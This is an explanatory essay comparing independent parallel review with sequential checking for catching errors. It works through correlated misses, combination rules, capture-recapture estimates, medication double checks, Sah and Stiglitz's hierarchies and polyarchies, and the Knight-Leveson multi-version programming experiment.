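# Independent parallel review compared with sequential checks for catching undetected errors

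## What parallel review and sequential checking are, and the arithmetic of a second look

Having a second person check work for errors is a common safeguard in medicine, aviation, scientific publishing and software development. Organisations arrange it in two main ways. In parallel independent review, two or more reviewers examine the same work without knowing what the others found, and someone then combines their findings. In a sequential check, a second reviewer examines the work knowing the first reviewer's result. Even with the same two people, the two arrangements can leave different numbers of errors, and the evidence on which leaves fewer is mixed.

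Take a technical manual that makes 1,000 factual statements, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Anna and Ben.

Under parallel review, Anna and Ben each get a clean copy. Anna reads all 1,000 statements and marks the ones she thinks are wrong. Ben does the same on his own copy, that afternoon or a week later, without seeing her marks. An editor then compares the two lists and needs a rule for the statements that only one of them marked.

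In a sequential check, Anna marks the only copy and hands it to Ben, who reads it with her marks in view. He can agree with a mark, strike it out or add his own. The editor receives a single list, and nobody can tell what Ben would have marked on a clean copy.

People who compile systematic reviews, which pool the results of many published trials, use both methods to extract data from trial reports. Either two people extract the data independently and compare, or one person extracts it and another verifies it. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, looked for studies comparing the two methods and found one, from 2006, covering 30 trials. Independent extraction produced 21.7% fewer errors, though Mathes and colleagues call this a relative difference in their table and a risk difference in their text. It also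 took 49 minutes longer on average, and the pooled results hardly changed. This evidence is thin, and it comes from a task in which the first person produces the data table rather than reviewing someone else's.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of errors that the reviewer fails to report. If Anna reports 70 of the 100 errors, her miss rate is 0.3 and her sensitivity, the share she does report, is 0.7. A false alarm is an objection to something that was right. If Anna also marks 45 of the 900 correct statements, her false alarm rate is 5% and her specificity, the share of correct statements she leaves alone, is 95%. Sensitivity and specificity, like most of the mathematics below, come from medical testing, where a "positive" is a result that indicates disease.

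Measuring a miss rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find. Nobody knows that number for ordinary work, so experimenters often insert errors on purpose (planted errors) and count how many the reviewers report.

### Order, knowledge and the combination rule

People often use "double checking" without distinguishing the order of the readings, what the second reader knows, and the rule for combining two opinions into one decision. Each can vary independently.

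In English breast screening, one reader always goes first, but a software setting determines whether the second can see the first's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, describe how the system, with that setting on, displays only the word "Entered" where the first opinion would be, so the second reader is blinded. Similarly, Ben can read on Tuesday what Anna read on Monday and the review still counts as parallel, provided her marks stay hidden. But if Anna tells Ben that chapter four is a mess, even without showing him her marks, his reading becomes a primed check, meaning one in which the first person has shared information that may influence the second.

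The team must also choose a rule for combining the reviewers' results. Cochrane, which sets standards for systematic reviews in health care, requires that at least two people extract outcome data independently and that the team define in advance how it will resolve disagreements.

Despite its similar name, serial testing in medicine differs from a sequential check because the first result decides whether there is a second test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure, in which typically only people who test positive on the first test get the second. If Anna and Ben checked the manual this way, Ben would look only at the 115 statements Anna had marked. He would remove most of her 45 false alarms but could not recover any of the 30 errors she missed, because he would never read them. In a sequential check,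 Ben reads everything, including the 885 statements Anna passed. Findings about serial testing therefore make sequential checking look worse than it is.

The word "parallel" is also ambiguous. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, a page on testing animals, uses it for the rule that an animal counts as positive if any test is positive. But the page also says that the second test usually goes to the animals that were negative on the first, so the tests are done one after another.

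*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) distinguishes the order in which tests are run from the rule for combining their results, and shows that for a given pair of tests and a given rule, the order doesn't affect accuracy. Running the tests one after the other only saves tests, because the first result is sometimes enough to decide the outcome. This carries over to reviewers only if Ben reads the manual the same way whether or not he has seen Anna's marks. Her marks may influence him, whereas a blood assay's result doesn't depend on what an earlier assay showed.

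### How many errors survive two readings

If the editor acts on anything that either reviewer marks, an error survives only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates. When both rates are 0.3, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Anna misses 30 of the 100 errors, Ben finds 21 of those 30, and 9 remain.

"Independent" has two meanings here that are often confused. Reviewers work independently when neither knows what the other found. Their misses are statistically independent when Ben is no more likely to miss an error that Anna missed than one she caught. An editor can arrange for separate work by sending each reviewer a clean copy, but statistical independence depends on the reviewers and the errors. It can fail even for reviewers who have never met, for instance because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

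When it fails in the unhelpful direction, so that two reviewers overlook the same errors more often than their separate miss rates would predict, their misses are correlated. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p, and a correlation r between their misses, the rule becomes

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p).

The first term is the earlier product, and the second is the increase due to overlap, which is zero when r = 0. When r = 1, the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors and the sum reduces to p, so Ben's review catches nothing new. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.4, the sum is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.174, so 17.4% of errors get past both reviewers, nearly double the 9% when r = 0.

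Ben still finds 70 of the 100 errors in that calculation, but more of them are ones Anna also found. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among cases the first caught and less sensitive among those it missed. In the manual, Ben catches 82% of the errors Anna caught and 42% of the errors she missed, and only his catches in the second group help the editor.

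Engineers who assess nuclear plants have used an equivalent formula for decades. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook method from 1983, gives the chance that a second action fails after a first has failed as a + (1−a)k, where k is the second action's ordinary failure rate and a is the degree of dependence. Multiplying this by the first failure rate and setting both rates to p gives the expression above, with a in place of r. In THERP, 5% is low dependence, 14.3% is moderate and 50% is high. These levels would leave about 10, 12 and 19.5 errors in the manual.

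Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for those levels. Their preliminary estimates, from students running a simplified reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100%, and each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The estimates also concern successive actions by the same student, so they don't provide a value of r for two separate reviewers. The formula is correct, but r has to be estimated from data, and it will differ from one kind of work to another.

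Real reviewers seldom have equal miss rates. In the general formula, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance term, which measures how far their misses go together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses this formula for a pair of tests on sheep. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the upper limit of the covariance, which means that the pair can never miss more than the better reviewer alone would. If Anna misses 20% of the errors and Ben misses 40%, together they miss 8% if their misses are independent and 20% if their misses overlap as much as possible. The covariance can also be negative. If Anna knows the chemistry in the manual and Ben knows the wiring, they may miss fewer errors than the product of their miss rates predicts.

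Fanshawe and colleagues use real data from a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. If a second test had the same sensitivity and its misses were independent of the first's, the pair would catch 99%. With a correlation of 0.5 between misses, they would catch 94.5%. The second test actually missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair still caught 90%. Ten cancers are far too few to establish the true figure, but the example shows how much the expected gain depends on the assumed value of r.

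Correlated misses are also hard to detect from the reviewers' lists. An editor can use two separate lists to estimate how many errors the manual held. If Anna and Ben each found 70 real errors and 49 are on both lists, then Ben found 70% of Anna's errors. He presumably found about 70% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 100. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.4, the overlap grows to about 57 and the same calculation gives a total of about 85. The editor, who has 83 confirmed errors, would then conclude that two or three are left when 17 are.

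### What each combination rule costs

So far the editor has acted on any objection. The editor could instead act only when both reviewers object, or send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. The table gives the results for the manual, assuming that every reader, including the arbitrator, misses 30% of errors and wrongly marks 5% of correct statements, and that all misses and false alarms are independent.

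| Rule | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70 | 45 |
| Act on any objection | 91 | 88 |
| Act only if both object | 49 | 2 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 78 | 7 |

Acting only on objections that both reviewers raise catches fewer errors than one reviewer working alone. An organisation that adds a second reviewer and requires the two to agree gets fewer false alarms but misses more errors. It may want that trade-off, but it should not describe the result as a stricter search for errors.

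Acting on every objection from either reader catches the most errors, but the second reader adds more false alarms per error caught than the first. Anna's reading yields 70 errors and 45 false alarms, and Ben's adds 21 errors and about 43 false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports a similar pattern in 99,013 breast screens. The first radiologist's recalls included 616 cancers and 2,312 false positives, or fewer than four false positives per cancer. The women recalled only by the second radiologist added 82 cancers and 530 false positives, or between six and seven per extra cancer. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which may be five minutes with a reference book for a manual but can be a biopsy on a healthy woman in screening.

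Arbitration falls between the other two rules and needs a third opinion on about 128 of the 1,000 statements. It is the European standard for mammograms, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The figure of 78 may be too low, since judging a statement that someone has already questioned is probably easier than spotting it unprompted. But arbitration cannot catch an error that neither reviewer marked, and it can reject a correct objection.

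Correlation also moves these figures closer to those of a single reviewer. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4, and so do their false alarms, acting on any objection catches 83 errors with 71 false alarms, and requiring agreement catches 57 errors with 19 false alarms.

### Where views part

If an editor acts on any objection, the number of surviving errors is the number Anna misses multiplied by the chance that Ben also misses the errors she missed. Disagreements about double checking are about these two quantities, and they depend on three questions.

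Knowing the first result may change the second reading, and the arithmetic doesn't determine in which direction. Ben might defer to Anna's marks, or assume an unmarked page has no errors, and then he will miss more of the errors she missed. He might instead skip what she has dealt with and spend his time on the rest, and so miss fewer of them.

The calculations above held p at 0.3 whether a reviewer worked alone or in a pair. If Anna and Ben both check less carefully because someone else is also looking, which psychologists call social loafing, p rises for both. With independent misses, the pair does no better than one reviewer at 30% once each person's miss rate reaches about 55%. At r = 0.4, the break-even point is about 45%.

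The remaining question is whether separated reviewers miss different errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US body that issues guidance on drug safety, considers two people checking independently unlikely to make the same mistake. Separation alone would ensure this only if it kept r, the correlation between the reviewers' misses, close to zero. This assumption matters more the better the reviewers are. At a miss rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.4 roughly doubles the errors that get past both reviewers. At a miss rate of 5%, the same correlation raises the share of errors that both miss from 0.25% to 2.15%, a more than eightfold increase.

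## The arguments for separate readings, for an informed second reader, and for a better single check

Some people who design checks want Ben to judge for himself before he sees Anna's judgement. Others would show him her marks so that he could use the work she has already done. Still others would leave Ben out and spend the time he would have taken on Anna's reading instead.

### The case for separate readings

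The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) makes the best-known case for having checkers work separately, mainly because the first can influence the second. *Independent Double Checks*, its 2019 newsletter article, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says "this is 5 units of insulin," and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects that answer, and people tend to see what they expect, which psychologists call confirmation bias. ISMP wants the second person to start from the prescription instead. For example, after a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, a nurse recalculates the dose from the order before comparing results. David U (2003), in *Double-Checking*, adds that the checker should not know how the first person did the calculation either.

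A case reprinted in U shows how easily expectation can influence an independent check. A pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist independently redid the calculation and also got 0.068, but then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. By the time he compared the two numbers, he knew what the answer ought to be. Someone who had not done the calculation, or a program that compared the two entries, would probably have had a better chance of noticing the error.

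Separate readings also help an editor judge how far to trust each mark. Suppose Anna and Ben separately check the manual from the previous section, which has 100 errors in 1,000 statements. Each has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and their results are statistically independent. Both mark about 51 statements, of which 49 are wrong, so a statement with two marks is almost certainly an error. Only one of them marks another 128, of which 42 are wrong, so a statement with one mark has about a one-in-three chance of being an error. Neither marks the remaining 821, of which 9 are wrong, or about one in a hundred. An editor who has time to check only 128 statements can choose the ones with a single mark. If Ben works on Anna's marked copy, the editor can't sort the statements this way.

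### Estimating the errors that both readers missed

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, explained in a one-page note how the overlap between two separate lists gives an estimate of the errors that neither reader found. Suppose a text contains M errors, and the first reader notices any given error with probability p and the second with probability q. The first should find about Mp errors and the second about Mq. If the two probabilities are independent, which Polya calls an essential assumption, about Mpq errors should appear on both lists. Write A, B and C for the numbers that the first reader, the second reader and both readers actually found. Then

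A × B / C ≈ (Mp × Mq) / Mpq = M.

Because p and q cancel, the editor doesn't need to know how good either reader is. Between them the readers found A + B − C different errors, and subtracting this from the estimated total leaves (A − C)(B − C)/C errors that both missed.

If Anna finds 20 errors, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

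Ecologists call this the capture-recapture estimate. They use it to count the fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. The method is older than Polya's note. Bogomolny, in *Proofreading Example*, traces it to a probability textbook by William Feller, who remarked that Ernest Rutherford had used the approach to count scintillations, the flashes that radiation produces on a screen. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) states that no rigorous theorem supported Polya's argument, and supplies one.

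The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the overlap had been 9, the same calculation would have given about 7 unfound errors, and an overlap of 11 would have given about 3. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate. Plus Magazine explains that two readers who find plenty of errors but none in common are probably not very good, and that many more errors are likely to remain.

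The editor must also remove the false alarms before using the formula. Anna and Ben each mark 115 statements, including false alarms, and 51 statements are on both lists. With those figures, the formula gives about 259 errors in a manual that has 100, because false alarms lengthen both lists but Anna and Ben rarely mark the same ones.

Correlated misses instead lower the estimate, because they raise C and the formula divides by C. Suppose the text has 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard. Anna finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and Ben finds 60% and 15%. Within each group their misses are independent. Anna's list then has 16 + 4 = 20 errors and Ben's has 12 + 3 = 15. The expected overlap is 9.6 easy errors and 0.6 hard ones, or about 10. These are the same three numbers as before, so the editor again concludes that 5 errors remain, when 15 do. The editor cannot tell the two situations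 apart from the lists. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, objected on similar grounds to a model in which a reader has one fixed chance of detecting every misprint. He warned that its conclusions can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to detect than others.

If Anna concentrates on the chemistry and Ben on the wiring, the estimate will be too high instead. The editor will then order an unnecessary third reading, which is usually better than printing errors.

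If Ben has seen Anna's list, their overlap can't be used to estimate how many errors remain, however good a reader he is. The estimate works only if his success on her 20 errors shows how well he finds errors in general, and it doesn't show that once she has pointed them out. Suppose he agrees with all 20 and adds 5 of his own. Then A = 20, B = 25 and C = 20, so the formula gives a total of 25, with none remaining. The estimate of remaining errors is zero whenever he accepts all her marks, however many errors he misses elsewhere. If he skips the statements she marked, C is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

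### The claim that double checks catch 95% of errors

According to ISMP, studies show that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, so a check can cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 0.5% is the share of work that contains an error (10%) multiplied by the share of errors that the checker misses (5%). U's article contains an earlier version of this calculation, in which a pharmacy makes errors in 5% of prescriptions and a checker misses 5% of those, leaving errors in 0.25% of prescriptions.

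The earlier version resembles the p² formula for two reviewers, but it involves only one. The first 5% is the rate at which one person makes errors, and the second is the rate at which another person fails to notice them. The claim therefore amounts to saying that this reviewer has a sensitivity of 95%. An editor can't use it to work out how many errors remain when two people review a third person's work.

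The 95% figure comes mainly from pharmacies. ISMP cites a 1998 study that tracked dispensing errors and a 2001 study that planted errors in medication carts and sample orders. Pharmacy Times (2003) gives a range of 93% to 97% for studies with planted errors. But ISMP's table of evidence also includes detection rates of 58% in anaesthesia and 15% for nurses in a simulation who had to notice that a drug was meant for another patient. A 10% error rate would fall to 4.2% with 58% detection, but only to 8.5% with 15% detection. "Up to 95%" accurately describes the better results, but calculating a fall from 10% to 0.5% means expecting a detection rate near the top of the range.

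The calculation also assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch an error whatever its cause, but ISMP itself says otherwise. It separates endogenous errors, which arise in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from exogenous errors, which arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. It accepts that the same label may well mislead a second person. If half the errors were exogenous and the checker caught only 50% of them, while still catching 95% of the rest, the error rate would fall from 10% to 2.75%. That would still be a large improvement, but more than five times as many errors would get through as the headline figure implies.

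None of this directly supports separate checking over informed checking, because the 95% detection rate is for only one kind of check. ISMP concedes in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, its reply to a 2019 systematic review, that none of the review's 13 studies compared error rates under independent and primed checks. ISMP's preference for independence therefore rests largely on the argument about confirmation bias. It recommends independent checks only for a few high-risk drugs, patients and tasks, because staff who must check everything run out of time to check properly.

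### The case for an informed second reader

Practitioners often disagree with ISMP about whether the two checks should be separate. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Checking together is even less independent than checking sequentially, but people want to know what a colleague found for much the same reasons in both cases.

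Reviewers who don't know what others have checked may all check the same thing. ISMP describes a hospital deciding whether nurses should keep recalculating cancer patients' body surface area, which determines their chemotherapy dose. The hospital might find that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated it already, while nobody has checked that the chemotherapy is for the right cycle and day. ISMP uses the example to argue for placing independent checks more carefully. The example also supports telling each checker what the earlier ones covered.

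An informed reader can also spend more time where the first reader was unsure. Suppose Anna gives Ben her marked copy and a list of 200 unmarked statements she couldn't verify, and 20 of the 30 errors she missed are on that list. Ben reads those 200 slowly, which halves his miss rate there to 15%, and hurries through the rest, where his miss rate rises to 40%. He then misses 3 + 4 = 7 errors, compared with 9 at his usual pace. But Ben only gains if Anna's doubts help predict which errors she missed. If they don't help at all, only about 7 of the 30 errors will be on her list, and Ben will miss about 10. People are often confidently wrong, so the editor would want evidence that Anna's doubts predict her misses before relying on this.

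The first reader's reasoning can be useful even when her marks aren't. If Anna explains that she marked a pressure because the author had converted it from the wrong unit, Ben can check every other conversion for the same mistake. With a clean copy, he would have to discover the pattern himself. He can also test her reasons, which is sometimes quicker than starting again. ISMP's objection still applies, because a plausible explanation can lead him to repeat her mistake as easily as it can help him find other errors.

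### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied a similar choice in organisations that decide which projects to fund. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) compares two ways of arranging a pair of evaluators who both make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau evaluates every project and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau, which makes the final decision. In a polyarchy, a project goes to one of two firms, and if that firm rejects it, the other can still accept it.

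If each evaluator independently approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p). The second probability is larger unless p is 0 or 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

In this example, there are 100 good projects, each worth a gain of 1, and 100 bad ones, each causing a loss of 1. Each evaluator approves 70% of the good projects and 20% of the bad. The table includes simultaneous committees, in which every member evaluates every project. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added these to the comparison in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Net gain is calculated before subtracting the cost of evaluation.

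| Arrangement | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net gain | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Hierarchy | 49 | 4 | 45 | 290 |
| Polyarchy | 91 | 36 | 55 | 310 |
| Committee of two, both must approve | 49 | 4 | 45 | 400 |
| Committee of two, one approval is enough | 91 | 36 | 55 | 400 |

The polyarchy does better here. Sah and Stiglitz explain why by looking at the projects that would get one approval and one rejection if two evaluators reviewed everything. This group would contain 42 good projects and 32 bad ones. The polyarchy accepts them all and the hierarchy rejects them all, so the polyarchy comes out ahead by 10. With 300 bad projects instead of 100, the group would contain 42 good projects and 96 bad ones, and the hierarchy would come out ahead by 54.

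For the editor of a manual, accepting a project corresponds to printing a statement. In a hierarchy, the editor prints a statement only if both reviewers pass it, and so acts on an objection from either one. This arrangement therefore lets the fewest errors through, although the name "hierarchy" might suggest that a junior reviewer defers to a senior one.

Nearly all of this comes from the combination rule. Hierarchies and polyarchies are both sequential, so comparing them doesn't compare sequential with parallel review. The committees in the table allow a cleaner comparison. A hierarchy accepts exactly the same projects as a committee whose members must both approve, and a polyarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that needs one approval. As with the medical tests that Böttcher and colleagues studied, the order changes only the number of evaluations, shown in the last column.

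The saving in that column can be large for projects, about a quarter in this example, but it would be small for the manual. If Ben skips the 115 statements Anna has already marked, they make 1,885 readings instead of 2,000, a saving of about 6%. Most statements in a decent manual are correct, so the first reviewer passes most of them and the second still has to read them. Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential evaluation also takes longer, because the second evaluator can't start until the first has finished.

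A second evaluator could affect more than the cost in two ways. One is that people may judge differently when they know about each other. Sah and Stiglitz consider evaluators who see a noisy estimate of each project's value and choose a cut-off for approval. They show that if both bureaus use the same cut-off, a hierarchy will set it lower than a polyarchy would, because the first evaluator knows that approvals will be rechecked and the second knows that the projects have already passed one check. These adjustments can change which arrangement is better. When evaluators don't adjust their cut-offs, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example Sah and Stiglitz solve with adjustable cut-offs, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good.

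Even this effect doesn't depend on the order. Apart from evaluation costs, a committee whose members must both approve has the same profit formula as a hierarchy, so its members have the same reason to relax.

The first evaluator could instead pass on more than a yes or no. Sah and Stiglitz note that if a higher bureau received the lower bureau's observation, it would combine it with its own. But they assume that bureaus can send only a verdict, because communication is costly and people can't fully explain what they know. This simplification is reasonable for comparing economic systems, but it removes both the main advantage that an informed second reader is supposed to have and the main danger, so we can't use the model to decide whether Ben should see Anna's marks.

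### The case for a better single check

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, relaxing a little because somebody else will check is sensible. On a hospital ward, this may be why a second check achieves less than expected. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how staff at a children's hospital in Michigan reached this view. They had run at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow the double-check procedure more closely, without an appreciable change in medication errors, and eventually asked whether the procedure was a good idea at all.

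Konwinski and colleagues first argue that redundancy is an idea from engineering. A pump works just as well when there is a second pump, but a nurse who knows that a colleague will check may take less care without noticing it. This is called social loafing, and they conclude that some of the errors second checkers catch would not have happened if the first person had been working alone. They add that people trade thoroughness for speed when they believe others will be thorough. A busy nurse has several reasons to be quick when a pharmacist has prepared the drug, a scanner has read it and a colleague is about to check it.

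This argument's strength depends on how good the second check is. Suppose a nurse working alone makes errors in 10% of doses. If a checker catches 95% of errors, the pair can't do worse than the single nurse, however much the first nurse loafs, because even if every dose were wrong, only 5% would get through. If the checker catches 58%, the pair loses its advantage once the first nurse's error rate reaches about 24%. If the checker catches 15%, a rise from 10% to 12% is enough. So loafing can cancel the benefit only if real double checks fall well short of ISMP's 95%.

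The second argument is that required double checks take time. Nurses on the unit took 2 to 32 minutes to find a colleague for a double check, 7.5 minutes on average, and the computer stayed locked until the colleague signed. Documenting the drug took another 5.25 to 8.5 minutes. Dropping the requirement for most of these drugs saved roughly five hours of nursing time a day. Nurses still asked a colleague when they had a question, but the first nurse now decided whether she needed a second opinion.

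Konwinski and colleagues also report that errors with the drugs concerned fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the following year. This is weak evidence that single checks are safer, because there was no comparison unit and staff had just been told in training why single checks were better. Removing the second nurse also removes someone who might notice and report an error, so reports could fall even if errors did not. A summary of the journal article on the project, *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024), claims only that double checks had no impact on reported medication events compared with single checks. If that is right, the time saved is still a good reason to drop them. The trials with nurses, which later sections cover, give a better test.

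Defenders of a second checker can reply that people are bad at finding their own mistakes. Pharmacy Times describes a pharmacy simulation in which participants were significantly better at finding other people's errors than their own. This objection is serious when the single checker is the nurse who prepared the dose, but it is weaker for the manual because Anna didn't write it.

If each full reading takes ten hours, the editor can pay Ben for ten hours or Anna for ten more. If their misses are independent and the editor acts on any objection, Anna and Ben together miss 9% of the errors, so Anna alone would have to cut her miss rate from 30% to below 9% to do better. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, she only has to get it below 17.4%. Slower reading, a list of specific things to look up, or a second pass a week later might achieve that. But if Anna knows nothing about wiring, she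 will catch few more wiring errors in another ten hours, and the editor would do better to hire an electrician.

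## Why separated reviewers can still miss the same errors

A fourth position on double checking is that keeping reviewers apart stops them from influencing each other but doesn't remove shared causes. A shared cause is anything that leads two reviewers to miss the same error, such as common training, the same faulty reference book or an error that is hard for everyone to see. If the editor's first reviewer, Anna, is a chemist, an electrician would probably catch wiring errors that she can't, but a second chemist might not, even if he worked in another city and had never heard of her.

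Most of the theory comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that ran a pair of programs and compared their outputs. Airbus used one to control the A310's wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the outputs diverged too far. Swedish State Railways used another for signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A disagreement is therefore fairly safe. The danger is that both programs fail on the same input, just as two reviewers can miss the same error. The method was always expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that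 language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

### Some errors are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even when the programmers don't communicate. Their argument applies almost unchanged to reviewers.

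Call an error's difficulty t. This is the share of all the reviewers the editor might hire who would miss that error. If the editor picks Anna and Ben separately and neither influences the other, each misses a given error with probability t, and both miss it with probability t². Averaging over all the errors gives

P(both miss) = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t.

The last step uses the definition of variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The first term is the product rule from the opening section, and the variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty.

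Suppose 50 of the manual's 100 errors are easy to catch and 50 are hard, and that Anna and Ben, working separately, each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each then misses 5 easy errors and 35 hard ones, a miss rate of 40%. The product rule predicts that 16 errors (40% × 40% of 100) will survive both reviews. But both reviewers miss 1% of the easy errors (0.5) and 49% of the hard ones (24.5), so 25 survive on average. The extra 9 come from the variance in miss rates across errors.

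Even with a clean copy, Ben misses 62.5% of the errors that Anna missed, compared with 40% of errors overall, because most of the errors she missed are hard.

A variance can't be negative, so on average at least as many errors survive as the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two figures match only if all errors that occur in practice are equally hard to catch. A manual is very unlikely to meet that condition, since most readers would notice "teh" typed for "the" but miss a pressure misquoted by 2%.

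The formula gives an average over all the pairs the editor might have hired, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to the difference between one device's reliability and the average for its type.

Dividing the variance by p(1−p) gives the correlation r from the opening section, which here is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. But Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture how failures coincide, and adding more reviewers shows why. The table gives the number of errors, out of 100, that all the reviewers miss. In the last column, every reviewer misses the same 20 errors, and each misses 25% of the other 80.

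| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard | 20 errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 17 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 20 |

The last two columns have the same miss rate and the same r, so an editor with two reviewers couldn't tell them apart. In one case, a third reviewer would catch about eight more errors, and ten reviewers would catch nearly all the errors. In the other, a third reviewer would catch about four more, and ten would still miss a fifth of the errors.

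Differences in difficulty can do more harm under a majority vote, the rule Eckhardt and Lee studied. Suppose the editor hires three reviewers and corrects a statement only if at least two of them mark it. If every error had a 40% chance of getting past each reviewer, the panel would miss 35% of them. With the mix of easy and hard errors, it misses 40.6%, slightly more than one reviewer alone. The panel is better than one reviewer on the easy errors but worse on the hard ones. About two-thirds of the hard errors that get marked are marked by only one reviewer, so the editor doesn't correct them.

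### Reviewers who work in different ways

So far the editor has drawn both reviewers from the same pool. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each input has two difficulties, one for each method.

For the manual, let t₁ be the chance that a reviewer with Anna's training misses a given error, and t₂ the chance that a reviewer with Ben's training misses it. The same averaging gives

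P(both miss) = (mean of t₁) × (mean of t₂) + covariance of t₁ and t₂.

The covariance is positive if the two kinds of reviewer tend to find the same errors hard to catch. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative.

Suppose half the errors concern chemistry and half concern wiring. Anna misses 10% of the chemistry errors and 70% of the wiring errors, and Ben does the opposite, so each still misses 40% overall. The chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for either subject, so 7 of the 100 errors survive. If Ben is equally likely to miss the errors Anna finds hard and the ones she finds easy, the covariance is zero and 16 survive. If Ben has the same miss rates as Anna in each subject, 25 survive. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from how much their weaknesses overlap.

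The 7% figure holds only if the two reviewers' weaknesses are exactly opposite. Real reviewers will probably share some weaknesses, because a subtle error in a footnote is hard for both chemists and electricians to spot.

However, there is a simple reason to expect mixing to help. Since (t₁ − t₂)² can't be negative, t₁t₂ is never more than the average of t₁² and t₂². So, on average, a mixed pair leaves no more errors than the midpoint between the number left by two reviewers of Anna's kind and the number left by two of Ben's. But a mixed pair can still do worse than two of the better reviewers, so being different isn't enough reason to hire a poor one. If Anna's kind misses 10% of every sort of error and Ben's kind misses 50%, two Annas leave 1% and the mixed pair leaves 5%.

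### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers working apart would make the same mistakes, and designed an experiment to test whether their programs fail independently. They asked seniors and graduate students to write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The students finished 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine.

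The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove problems that an earlier experiment had exposed. They answered students' questions by email so that nobody would pick up an accidental hint in conversation. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

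Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be plausibly due to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

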